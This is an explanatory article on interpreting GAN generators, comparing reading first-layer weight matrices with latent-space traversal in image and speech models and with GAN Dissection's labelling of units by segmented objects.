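# Interpreting GAN generators: reading the weights compared with latent traversal and GAN Dissection

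## How a GAN generator turns a latent vector into an image or a sound

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn together from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces or recordings of spoken words. One of them, the generator, takes a short list of random numbers and computes a new image or sound from it. The other, the discriminator, takes an image or sound and computes how likely it is to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) as a two-player game. If z stands for the list of random numbers, G(z) for the generator's output, x for a real example and D for the probability that the discriminator computes, the two networks share one quantity:

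V = mean of log D(x) over real examples + mean of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random lists z

Training alternates between changing the discriminator's weights to raise V and changing the generator's weights to lower it. The generator never receives real examples and learns only through the discriminator, whose output shows which way to change each of the generator's weights. In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) describe the discriminator as an adaptive loss function that is no longer needed once the generator is trained.

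The original training method is hard to get to work. The generator may produce the same output whatever numbers go in, a failure called mode collapse. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) also lists cases where the discriminator's loss drops to zero so quickly that the generator gets no usable signal. In many later GANs, including the speech models below, the discriminator computes an unbounded score instead of a probability. It is trained to widen the gap between its mean scores for real and generated examples. If there is a limit on how steeply the score can change, this gap estimates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

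Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have dominated visual generation since 2020, according to *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026). Adversarial training is still used where speed matters, because a GAN generates its output in one pass. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used a single adversarial loss to turn a diffusion model into a one-step text-to-image generator. This generator beat the many-step original on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

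### The first layer as a sum of weight matrices

The list of random numbers is the latent vector, which many papers call the latent code, and each number in it is a latent variable. The training objective V does not link any latent variable to a feature such as hair colour or a vowel. If such a link exists after training, it is a by-product, and researchers have to find it.

Most generators of the kind discussed here descend from DCGAN, a design for generating images introduced in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015). Its first layer is fully connected, meaning that every latent variable has its own weight to every output value. The layer multiplies the latent vector by a matrix of these weights, and the network then reshapes the resulting list of values into a grid called the feature map. One axis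 of the grid is for channels, and the rest are for position (height and width for an image, time for a sound). A unit is a single channel with its values at all positions.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, write this step as y = Az + b, where A holds the weights and b is a bias, a set of constants that the layer adds whatever the input. There is a second way to write it that is more useful for anyone who wants to know what each variable contributes. Take all the weights in A that multiply the first latent variable and fold them into the same grid as the feature map. Call that grid W₁, do the same for the other variables, and the layer's output r becomes

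r = b + z₁·W₁ + z₂·W₂ + z₃·W₃ + …

Each latent variable has its own weight matrix W. The variable's value only sets how much of that matrix goes into the sum, and with which sign.

A generator with two latent variables, two channels (the rows) and two time steps (the columns) is small enough to work by hand. Let the bias be zero and the latent vector be (1, −0.5):

```
W1 = | 2  0 |        W2 = | 0   1 |
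     | 1  0 |             | 0  -1 |

r = 1 · W1 + (-0.5) · W2 = | 2  -0.5 |
                           | 1   0.5 |
```

The first variable fills the first time step, and the second variable fills the second, where it pushes the two channels in opposite directions. Many generators then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it would turn the −0.5 into 0, so the result would be the exact sum of the two variables' contributions only before the ReLU.

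### From feature map to output

Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, flattened DCGAN from two dimensions to one so that it could produce raw sound. Their network, WaveGAN, starts with a latent vector of 100 variables, each a random number between −1 and 1. Its fully connected layer, which has about 1.6 million weights, turns these into 16,384 values, and the network reshapes the values into a feature map of 1,024 channels by 16 time steps. (Donahue and colleagues list time first, as 16 by 1,024.) After a ReLU, five upsampling layers stretch the time axis and reduce the number of channels.

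| Stage | Time steps | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer, folded into a grid | 16 | 1,024 |
| Upsampling convolution 1 | 64 | 512 |
| Upsampling convolution 2 | 256 | 256 |
| Upsampling convolution 3 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Upsampling convolution 4 | 4,096 | 64 |
| Upsampling convolution 5 | 16,384 | 1 |

Each of these layers is a transposed convolution. It inserts zeros between neighboring time steps, three per gap in WaveGAN, and then slides learned filters along the result. Each filter is 25 steps long and covers all the incoming channels. At each position, the filter multiplies the values it covers by its weights and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form one channel of the next feature map. A last function maps the final channel to the range from −1 to 1. The output is a waveform of 16,384 samples, slightly more than one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second.

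Two properties of this process matter for interpretation. First, the 16 time steps keep their order, so the first shapes the beginning of the sound and the last shapes the end. Each step corresponds to 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds, but the effects of neighbouring steps overlap because the filters are longer than the gaps they bridge. Second, the convolutional filters work on the mixture that the first layer produces, so none of their weights belongs to a single latent variable. *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (Šegedin and Beguš, 2025) points out that only the fully connected layer has trainable parameters unique to each latent variable, unless extra connections carry the latent vector further into the network.

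### Where the latent vector enters in image generators

Only some architectures have such connections, and Progressive GAN has none. Karras and colleagues begin training on images of 4 by 4 pixels and add layers until the generator produces faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The 512 latent variables enter only at the first layer, which computes a feature map of 512 channels on a 4 by 4 grid. The paper lists this layer as a convolution, but because its input has a single position, every latent variable has its own weight to each of the 8,192 output values. The layer holds 4.2 million of the generator's 23.1 million parameters. Eight rounds of upsampling follow, each of which copies every value into a 2 by 2 block and then applies two ordinary convolutions. A last layer converts the channels to red, green and blue. The network divides its stored weights by a constant every time it runs, so the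 stored values differ from the ones it uses. The constant is the same throughout a layer, so comparisons between latent variables in the first layer still hold.

StyleGAN works quite differently. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, first pass the latent vector z through a mapping network of eight layers, which produces a second vector, w, also with 512 numbers. For every convolutional layer of the image-making part, 18 in all, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a bias) turns w into a style: one scale and one shift per channel. The layer then replaces each channel xᵢ with

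scaleᵢ · (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ) / (standard deviation of xᵢ) + shiftᵢ

The subtraction and division remove the channel's earlier mean and spread, so each style affects only one convolution before the next style replaces it. Once the styles were added, feeding the latent vector into the first layer no longer helped the network. Karras, Laine and Aila removed that input and started every image from the same learned constant, a 4 by 4 grid with 512 channels. FID improved from 5.34 to 5.07 on one face dataset and hardly changed on another, going from 4.85 to 4.88.

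StyleGAN uses w because z must follow a fixed random distribution. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. The generator must still turn every z into a plausible face, so the relation between z and the image's features must curve to avoid the missing combination. w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can make its relation to those features closer to linear. StyleGAN also adds fresh random noise at every layer, which changes details such as the position of single hairs and freckles, but not pose or identity. Comparing two outputs therefore requires holding that noise fixed.

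StyleGAN has no first layer like DCGAN's, which changes how its weights can be read. The sum of weight matrices here gives the styles, and it uses the numbers in w instead of those in z. Each variable's share is a list of scales and shifts with no positions, so it can only strengthen, weaken or shift a channel everywhere at once. StyleGAN2, a later version, kept the per-layer styles but moved the normalisation into the convolution because, according to De Mitri and colleagues, the original arrangement left blemishes like water drops in the pictures.

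BigGAN feeds its latent vector into both the first layer and later blocks. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced it to generate images of a requested category, so it also takes a class embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers for each category. The version for 128 by 128 pixel images has 120 latent variables, which the network splits into six chunks of 20. The first chunk goes into the first layer with the class embedding. Each of the other five goes into a different later block, also with the class embedding, and a linear map turns the two into a gain and a bias for every channel. Only 20 of the 120 variables therefore have weights in the first layer, and an analysis of that layer alone would miss the other 100. A variant, BigGAN-deep, feeds its whole latent vector of 128 numbers into the first layer and every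 block.

### Speech generators and the word code

In WaveGAN, nothing indicates which latent variables are worth examining. To address this, *CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš, 2020) adds a third network and uses part of the latent vector as a code. In ciwGAN (Categorical InfoWaveGAN), the code is one-hot, meaning that for any given sound one of its variables is 1 and the others are 0. The remaining latent variables are random numbers between −1 and 1, as in WaveGAN. The third network, called the Q-network, receives only the generated sound and estimates which code variable was 1. It has the same structure as the discriminator except that its last layer has one output for each code variable.

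Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, write the addition to the training objective as a cross-entropy term:

−λ · mean of log Q(G(z, c))

Here c is the code, Q is the probability that the Q-network gives to the correct code, and λ is the term's weight. Training changes both the Q-network and the generator to lower this term. Each round updates the discriminator five times, then the generator once based on the discriminator's score, and then the generator and the Q-network together once. The generator is thus trained to produce realistic sounds from which the Q-network can recover the code.

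The term doesn't refer to words, and in principle the generator could use the code for any property of the sound. Beguš argues that the generator uses it for words because the Q-network can recover the code most easily from them. After training, each variable in the code tends to make the generator produce one particular word, hence the name word code. People still help by cutting the words out of longer recordings beforehand and by choosing the number of codes, which works best when it matches the number of words.

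The ciwGAN that Šegedin and Beguš analyse has 100 latent variables, 9 of them word codes and 91 of them noise. It was trained on 5,803 recordings of nine words from TIMIT, a corpus of American English speech. Its layer sizes are the same as WaveGAN's, so the fully connected layer produces a feature map of 1,024 by 16 and the output has 16,384 samples. This model has no ReLU after the first layer, so the convolutions receive exactly the sum described above. Since one word code is 1 and the other eight are 0, that sum simplifies to the bias, plus the weight matrix of the chosen word, plus the 91 noise matrices, each multiplied by the value of its noise variable.

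### Three questions to ask of a trained generator

In latent traversal, the oldest and most common approach, a researcher changes an input and observes how the output changes. In the two-by-two example, raising the first latent variable from 1 to 2 doubles the first column of r and leaves the second unchanged. In a real generator, the difference then passes through all the later layers, and the researcher sees a different face or hears a different word.

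A researcher can also keep the input fixed, force a unit to a chosen value, and see what changes. Setting the second row of r to zero turns off the second unit, and the rest of the network runs as usual. GAN Dissection, a method for image generators, uses this approach to test whether particular units are responsible for trees or windows.

One can also read the weights without running the generator. The second column of W₁ is all zeros, so the first latent variable cannot affect the second time step of r for any latent vector. No number of generated samples could establish that with the same certainty. Šegedin and Beguš examine the word codes of ciwGAN through their weight matrices, and Shen and Zhou compute promising changes to the latent vector directly from A. But the certainty applies only to the layer whose weights one has read. A large entry in W₁ guarantees a large change in the feature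 map, but later convolutions may amplify or cancel that change.

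## Changing latent variables and watching the output

Latent traversal requires no knowledge of a generator's weights. A researcher only has to choose the latent vector and run the network. Studies of faces and of speech mostly follow the same steps:

1. Draw many random latent vectors from the training distribution and keep a record of them.
2. Generate an output from each one.
3. Label every output for one attribute, such as whether a face wears glasses or a recording contains the sound [s].
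4. Fit a statistical model that predicts the label from the latent vector. It picks out either a few latent variables or a direction n, a fixed vector that mixes many of them.
5. Take a latent vector z and move it along the direction, z′ = z + α·n, where α sets how far to go. Watch what happens to the output.
6. Repeat the move on new random latent vectors and count how often the attribute changes.

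The fitted model shows only a correlation between latent variables and labels. Moving the latent vector and comparing the outputs before and after is an experiment that tests for causation. Nothing else changes between the two runs, so the move must have caused any difference in the output.

### Interpolation and vector arithmetic in DCGAN

The best-known early examples come from the DCGAN paper, which Radford and colleagues posted in November 2015 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2016. In one experiment they interpolated between latent vectors. The points between two vectors a and b are

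(1 − t)·a + t·b, with t running from 0 to 1

A generator trained on about 3 million pictures of bedrooms produced images by interpolating between nine random latent vectors. Every image could pass for a bedroom. In one sequence a room without a window slowly gained a giant one, and in another what looked like a television turned into a window. These smooth changes are evidence against the generator having memorised its training images, which sudden jumps would have suggested. They do not show which latent variables control windows, because interpolation changes all 100 variables together.

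Vector arithmetic comes closer. Radford and colleagues took the idea from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, in which king − man + woman lands near queen. They chose generated faces that showed a concept, such as a smiling woman, and did the same sums with the latent vectors:

smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man → smiling man

Using one example per concept gave unstable results. Averaging the latent vectors of three examples made the results consistent, presumably because a single vector also determines unrelated features of its image, such as the background and lighting, and averaging dampens these. The same arithmetic on pixels produced only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

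The difference between two such averages is a direction in latent space. Radford and colleagues used four averaged examples of faces looking left and right to build a direction for turning the head, and adding varying amounts of it to random latent vectors changed the pose. They published sample images but no success rates, so it is hard to tell how often the method fails.

### Finding the variables behind a speech sound

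English speakers release a puff of air after the p in "pit" but not after the p in "spit". Beguš (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, trained a WaveGAN on 5,463 short recordings from TIMIT to test whether it would learn this pattern. Of these, 4,930 start with p, t or k followed by a vowel, and the other 533 have an [s] before the consonant. The generator learned to shorten the puff of air after [s], though imperfectly.

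To find the latent variables that control [s], Beguš generated 3,800 outputs and labelled them by hand. Only 271 of them, or 7.13%, contained an [s]. A logistic regression then related the labels to all 100 latent variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₁₀₀z₁₀₀

Here p is the probability that the output contains an [s], and variables with a β far from zero help predict whether it does. Beguš also fitted versions that allow curves instead of straight lines, but the relations were mostly linear and the rankings were similar. Seven variables, including z₁₁, stood out from the rest.

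The next step was to set these variables and generate new outputs. With all seven at 1 or −1, the edge of the training range, 73 of 100 outputs contained an [s] or something like it. Setting z₁₁ alone could produce a higher count, but only far outside that range. An [s] appeared in 87 of 100 outputs with z₁₁ at −15 and in 96 at −25. At −1, according to Beguš and Zhou, z₁₁ alone gives only a modest increase.

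The value may have to be so large because the first layer adds up weight matrices, each multiplied by one latent variable. If all the weights are about the same size and unrelated to each other, the other 99 variables, drawn at random between −1 and 1, typically contribute about 5.7 times one weight to each value of the feature map. At −1, z₁₁ contributes only one weight, which is easily outweighed by the others, but at −15 it contributes fifteen and outweighs them.

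Beguš also checked whether the regression had ranked the variables correctly. He set 31 of them, one at a time, to 4.5 or −4.5 and labelled 100 outputs for each. Variables with larger regression estimates tended to produce more outputs with [s], and some of those with the smallest estimates left the rate near the original 7%. Two exceptions were z₄₁ and z₉₈, which had modest estimates but produced [s] in a high share of outputs at ±4.5. The hissing noise disappeared once their values returned to the training range. Beguš left these two out of the main analysis because their effect may be a by-product of something else the network learned.

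The same caution applies to other results from outside the training range. When Beguš moved each of the seven variables from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5, the noise of the [s] gradually faded relative to the vowel until it was gone. This was clear for every variable except z₇₄. At the extreme values, the variables also gave the noise different spectra, so Beguš concludes that each variable probably controls its own phonetic property. Just before the [s] vanished, though, the spectra generally did not differ significantly. The evidence for separate functions therefore comes mainly from inputs the generator never received in training.

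### Following a latent variable through the layers

So far the researcher sees only the two ends of the network. Beguš and Zhou used the same generator to look at what happens in between. They take the N channels of one upsampling layer (which they call feature maps) after the ReLU and average them at each time step t:

average(t) = (c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + c_N(t)) / N

This reduces each layer to a single curve with the same time axis as the sound, which phoneticians can measure with their usual software.

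Beguš and Zhou then moved z₁₁ from 5 to −15 in steps of 2, kept the other 99 variables fixed, and plotted each layer's curve at all 11 values. In the first upsampling layer, four spikes grew as z₁₁ fell, while the rest of the curve hardly changed. The second layer turned the spikes into a longer, more detailed stretch of activation. In the third, this stretch became easier to tell apart from the vowel, and in the fourth the curve contained recognisable hissing, then silence, then the vibration of the vowel. Changing z₁₁ therefore causes an [s] to appear gradually in the sound, and a precursor of the [s] is visible in each of the four layers.

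They also measured how closely the curves match the finished sound. For this they used, among others, a ciwGAN trained on 996 items, some of which repeat their first syllable. Linguists call this repetition reduplication, and many languages use it to form new words. The table gives the correlation between each layer's curve and the output across 30 generated words:

| Upsampling layer | Time steps | Loudness | Pitch |
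|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The early layers seem to set the loudness at each moment, and later layers add the pitch. Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. A curve needs at least two time steps per vibration to show pitch directly, so the 256 steps of the second layer can show at most about 125 vibrations per second, which is below the pitch of many voices. Beguš and Zhou acknowledge that early layers might hold pitch in a more abstract form that the average would miss. Pitch followed a similar course in a deeper WaveGAN trained on 559,992 recordings of 508 words. Its correlation with the output was 0.85 in the last layer before the output and only 0.15 three layers earlier.

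Averaging over channels also hides which ones are responsible for a given sound. Beguš and Zhou found individual channels "highly sporadic": the same channel could respond differently to two similar sounds. The pattern was clearer when they averaged each channel of the fourth layer over 1,000 outputs, half with z₁₁ at −15 and half at 15, and sorted the channels into two groups. One group was active almost only during the [s], and the other during the whole syllable. They chose the number of groups themselves, and they did not switch any channels off to test whether the [s] would disappear.

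### When two variables have to move together

Sweeping one variable at a time works best if each variable controls a different feature of the output. Chen and Elsner (2023), in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, tested this with nasal sounds. In French, a nasal vowel can distinguish words without any nasal consonant nearby. In English, vowels become nasal only before consonants such as n and m. Chen and Elsner trained one ciwGAN on 8,729 English syllables and another on 4,686 French ones. They then followed Beguš's method, but used a neural network trained on real speech to do the labelling.

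For the English generator, regression identified seven latent variables that predicted nasal consonants. Only two of them, z₁₃ and z₉₀, had a strong effect when Chen and Elsner varied them between −5 and 5. When they varied the two together, z₉₀ accounted for most of the effect. No variable they tested controlled nasal vowels independently of nasal consonants. This fits the linguists' view that English has no separate feature for nasal vowels, but the labels for English vowels were also less reliable, because TIMIT does not mark nasal vowels. Chen and Elsner had to infer them by combining a vowel detector with a nasal detector trained on consonants.

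The French generator had separate variables for nasal vowels, which worked as a pair. The generator tended to produce a nasal vowel when z₈₈ was positive and z₉₁ was negative. Someone who moves only z₈₈ while z₉₁ takes random values will see an effect in only some outputs. The regression also misses this interaction, because it adds up the contributions of single variables and has no term for combinations. Chen and Elsner found the pattern by trying every combination of whole numbers from −5 to 5. That takes 121 settings for one pair, and 100 latent variables form 4,950 pairs.

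The results also depended on how often each type of syllable occurred in the training data. With balanced training data, the English generator could sometimes produce nasal vowels without a nasal consonant, and the French generator no longer had variables for nasal vowels alone. What a variable controls may therefore reflect how common a pattern was in the recordings as much as any rule of the language.

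### A linear boundary between labelled faces

In image generators, a single latent variable rarely has any special meaning, so researchers search for directions. InterFaceGAN, which Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced, assumes that a flat boundary divides the latent vectors of, for example, faces with glasses from those of faces without. If n is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, the attribute's score should depend only on the signed distance from it:

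score = λ · (n₁z₁ + n₂z₂ + … + n₅₁₂z₅₁₂)

The constant λ says how quickly the score changes. Adding α·n to the latent vector then raises the score by λα.

To find n, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN. A classifier, trained on photographs that people had annotated, scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For every attribute they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, since the classifier is less reliable in between. They used 70% of these to fit a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups. The table shows how often the boundary agreed with the classifier on the other 6,000 clear cases and on the 480,000 faces that they had not selected:

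| Attribute | Clear cases | Remaining faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The right-hand column tests the assumption better, and its figures are good but far from perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from the classifier's errors on ambiguous faces. The figure for glasses is also hard to interpret, because Progressive GAN rarely produces faces with glasses. If fewer than one face in five had glasses, always predicting "no glasses" would be right more than 80% of the time.

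Moving along the directions gives stronger evidence. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) edited 2,000 generated faces and rescored them with the classifier. Moving along the age direction in Progressive GAN raised the age score by 0.50, but also raised the "male" score by 0.35. Moving along the glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.24 and the "male" score by 0.37, so the side effect was larger than the intended one. The side effects were also not symmetrical. Adding glasses raised the age score by 0.19, while adding age raised the glasses score by only 0.08.

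A likely source is the training data, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people. The directions reflect this. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical, and Shen and colleagues measured 0.49 for age and gender and 0.52 for gender and glasses. Pose and smile were almost at right angles to everything else. To change age without changing gender, they subtract the part that the two directions share:

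n_age − (n_age · n_gender) · n_gender

The cosine between the original age direction and the gender direction is 0.49, so each unit of movement along the first also moves the latent vector 0.49 units along the second. The new age direction removes this gender component and keeps 87% of the original's length. In the published examples, faces edited this way grow older without becoming more male. The correction works only for labelled attributes, so anything else that tends to change with age, such as the background or clothes, can still change.

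Two attributes can change together even when their directions are at right angles. In w, the vector that StyleGAN computes from z, almost all the attribute directions are at right angles to each other, yet moving a face along the age direction can still add glasses. Shen and colleagues explain that the generator has learned a style of old age that includes glasses, and that the direction for this style happens to be perpendicular to the direction for glasses alone. Subtracting the part that the two directions share therefore changes almost nothing.

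StyleGAN has one advantage for this kind of study, which is that every layer receives w separately, so a researcher can change w in some layers and leave the others alone. When Shen and colleagues did this, changing w only in the first two of the 18 layers accounted for most of the change in pose (0.42 out of 0.51). The same two layers contributed almost nothing to smiles (0.02), for which the next four mattered most. This narrows the effect to a few layers, but each still has hundreds of channels.

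As with speech, distance matters for faces, and edited faces no longer looked like the same person beyond about 5 units from a given boundary. In 512 dimensions, fewer than one random latent vector in a million lies more than 5 units from such a boundary.

### Directions that come before their labels

GANSpace reverses the order of the search. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, first compute a set of directions and then look at images to see what each one does. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. Applying PCA to z would be useless, because z comes from a distribution that spreads equally in all directions. StyleGAN's w does not have this problem. Härkönen and colleagues draw many random z, compute w for each, and run PCA on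 the results. If V holds the components as columns and x says how far to move along each of them, an edit is

w′ = w + Vx

BigGAN has no w, so for this network they run PCA on the values that its first linear layer produces. A component found there is a pattern of layer values and not yet something one can add to z. To translate it, they draw new latent vectors zⱼ, compute the PCA coordinates xⱼ that each one leads to, and find the matrix U that makes

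sum over j of ‖U·xⱼ − zⱼ‖²

as small as possible. The columns of U are directions in z, and an edit becomes z′ = z + Ux.

In all the generators examined, changes of viewpoint and layout were confined to the first 20 or so components. For StyleGAN2, the first 100 of 512 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance. In a test with cat images, holding the first eight components fixed and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. When eight random directions were held fixed instead, almost everything changed.

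A component does not always match a single attribute, however. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the second component turned the head and also changed the apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers turned the head with less change in apparent gender. Other attributes still changed together even when edits were limited to certain layers. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth, probably because these features appear together in the training photographs. Some edits also work only on certain images. A direction that adds wrinkles to adults did almost nothing to a child's face, so someone who tested it only on children might conclude that it has no effect.

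Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They got less entangled edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components that need not be at right angles to each other.

Another remedy is to change individual style values instead of w. Each layer of StyleGAN2 turns w into styles, one number per channel, and in *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) changed these numbers one at a time. They found many that control a single visual attribute in one part of the picture. To find the number for a particular attribute, they used either a classifier or a few example images. They also introduced Attribute Dependency, a measure of how much an edit disturbs other attributes, and their edits caused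 less disturbance than those of earlier methods. This form of traversal also gives some information about the network's internals, since each style belongs to a known channel in a known layer, though the channel's effect on the picture still depends on all the layers after it.

*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to diffusion models. The method generates many images from one text prompt and turns each into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. It runs PCA on these lists and trains a small set of extra weights for each component. Each set works as a slider for one kind of variation. GANSpace doesn't need this training because it moves an existing input.

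### Effects that traversal misses

Traversal can show that an input affects the output, but only for attributes that somebody checks. If z₁₁ also changed the speaker's apparent age, a regression on labels for [s] would not reveal it. GANSpace finds directions without labels, but a person still has to look at the images to name them, and may overlook small or rare changes.

Checking the outputs takes a lot of work. Beguš labelled 6,900 outputs by hand to find and rank the variables for a single sound, and still tested only 31 of the 100 variables because testing all of them would have been impractical. A classifier can label many more outputs, as with the 500,000 faces for InterFaceGAN, but someone must first annotate examples to train it. Its mistakes also affect the result twice if the same classifier both helps to find the direction and judges the edits, as in InterFaceGAN.

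Even a complete set of labels would not show how the generator produces an effect. Suppose that raising a latent variable makes a window appear. One channel in a middle layer may produce it, or fifty channels may produce it together, and the image could be the same in both cases. Averaged curves and layer-by-layer edits narrow down where and when the effect occurs, but a researcher has to change the channels themselves to find out which ones are necessary.

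Ferenc Šegedin (2025), in *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, argues that changing the latent vector is a poor way to find out what a speech generator has learned about sounds apart from the words that contained them. He reasons that every change passes through the fully connected layer, where training fixes particular sounds at particular moments, so the outputs keep the structure of the training words. Šegedin instead skips this layer and feeds random feature maps directly into the convolutions.

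The first layer's arithmetic supports part of this argument. In WaveGAN, this layer adds up only 100 weight matrices, each scaled by one latent variable. Whatever values a researcher chooses for these variables, even −25, the result before the ReLU stays within a 100-dimensional slice of a 16,384-dimensional space. Latent traversal cannot produce feature maps outside this slice, though the convolutions might respond to them in interesting ways.

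Even inside the slice, the generator can produce sound sequences absent from its training data. About two in 3,000 of the outputs that Beguš inspected had missing or added sounds, such as an [s] followed directly by a vowel, which never occurs in the training recordings. Beguš and Zhou report that the generator trained on reduplication produced [səˈsiji] when the researcher set the variables for [s] and reduplication to extreme values together, although its training data had no reduplicated words beginning with [s]. Traversal can therefore reveal some generalisation beyond the training words, as long as the first layer can express it.

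## Labelling a unit by the objects it marks

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) start from a layer's channels instead of the latent vector. They argue that a layer's feature map must contain the information about every visible object, because the later layers compute the whole image from it. They ask whether a few units hold the information about an object such as a tree, or whether it is spread over all the units.

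GAN Dissection first labels each unit with an object, such as "tree", by comparing where the unit is active with where the trees are in the image. It then forces units off and on.

### From feature map to label

The labelling procedure has six steps:

1. Generate images from random latent vectors and save the feature map of the layer under study.
2. Run a segmentation network on the images. This is a separate network that assigns pixels to classes such as "table" or "sky".
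3. Take the map of one unit and enlarge it to the size of the image.
4. Choose a threshold t for this unit and one class. The unit "marks" every pixel where its enlarged map exceeds t.
5. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked pixels and the pixels of that class.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every class, and label the unit with the class that has the highest IoU.

Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network trained on photographs with labelled objects. It distinguishes 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also divided each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so that a unit can match, for example, the top of a chair.

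The enlarged map is coarse. In layer 4 of these generators, a unit has only 8 by 8 values for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, so each value covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The map cannot follow the outline of a chair at that resolution, so even a unit that responded only to chairs would have an IoU well below 1.

For the threshold, the method uses two quantities from information theory:

t = the threshold with the highest I / H

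The joint entropy H is the total uncertainty about whether the unit marks a random pixel and whether that pixel belongs to a table. The mutual information I is the part of that uncertainty that the two answers share. The ratio I/H is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It would also be 1 for a unit that marks everything except tables, but that unit would have an IoU of 0. Bau and colleagues choose the threshold t using different images from those used to compute the score.

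The score itself is

IoU = (mean number of pixels both marked and in the class) / (mean number of pixels marked, in the class, or both)

Both means include images that contain no table. If a unit is active in such an image, the denominator increases but the numerator doesn't, so the unit's IoU falls.

### What the units of scene generators match

Bau and colleagues applied this to Progressive GANs, each trained on one type of scene. In a generator of dining rooms, unit 65 of layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images. For two regions of the same size, an IoU of 0.34 means that about half of each overlaps the other. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit did not depend on one pattern of pixels. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas, and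 the best match had an IoU of 0.29.

The units' labels match the kinds of scene in the training photographs, even though these generators were trained without any labels. A kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies.

The type of label depends on the layer. These are the results for a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers:

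| Layer | What its units match |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost no objects; two units lean towards the ceiling |
| 4 to 7 | Many objects and parts of objects |
| 10 and later | Materials, edges and colours |

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes a somewhat different order in a small DCGAN trained on faces. It uses a method from game theory to estimate how much each of the network's 1,987 filters contributes to the pixels of 32 generated faces. Filters in the first layer contributed to facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. This does not contradict the table, because a first-layer unit can help produce an eye without being active only where the eye will be, and IoU would miss such a unit.

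Bau and colleagues also compared three versions of Progressive GAN. One change gave the discriminator statistics on how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect a generator that keeps producing similar images. Units then matched over 40% more kinds of objects, parts and materials. Also normalising the values at each position of the feature map increased the number of matching units by 19%. Image quality improved alongside these counts. In a bedroom generator, the number of matching units and their average IoU also rose during training. All these comparisons depend on the criterion for counting a unit as a match.

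### What an unrelated unit would score

In the comparison of scene types, a unit counts as matching a class if its IoU is above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy is above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the unit and the segmentation network agree, including those that both leave out. A made-up example, which is not from the paper, shows how little this can require. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, an object covers 10 of them, and a unit marks 10 with no regard to the object. On average, the unit will hit a tenth of the object, which is one pixel:

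| | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1 | 9 |
| Not marked | 9 | 81 |

IoU = 1 / (1 + 9 + 9) = 0.053

accuracy = (1 + 81) / 100 = 0.82

The unit passes both tests, although it contains no information about the object. The accuracy test is especially weak here because a unit that marked nothing would score 0.90.

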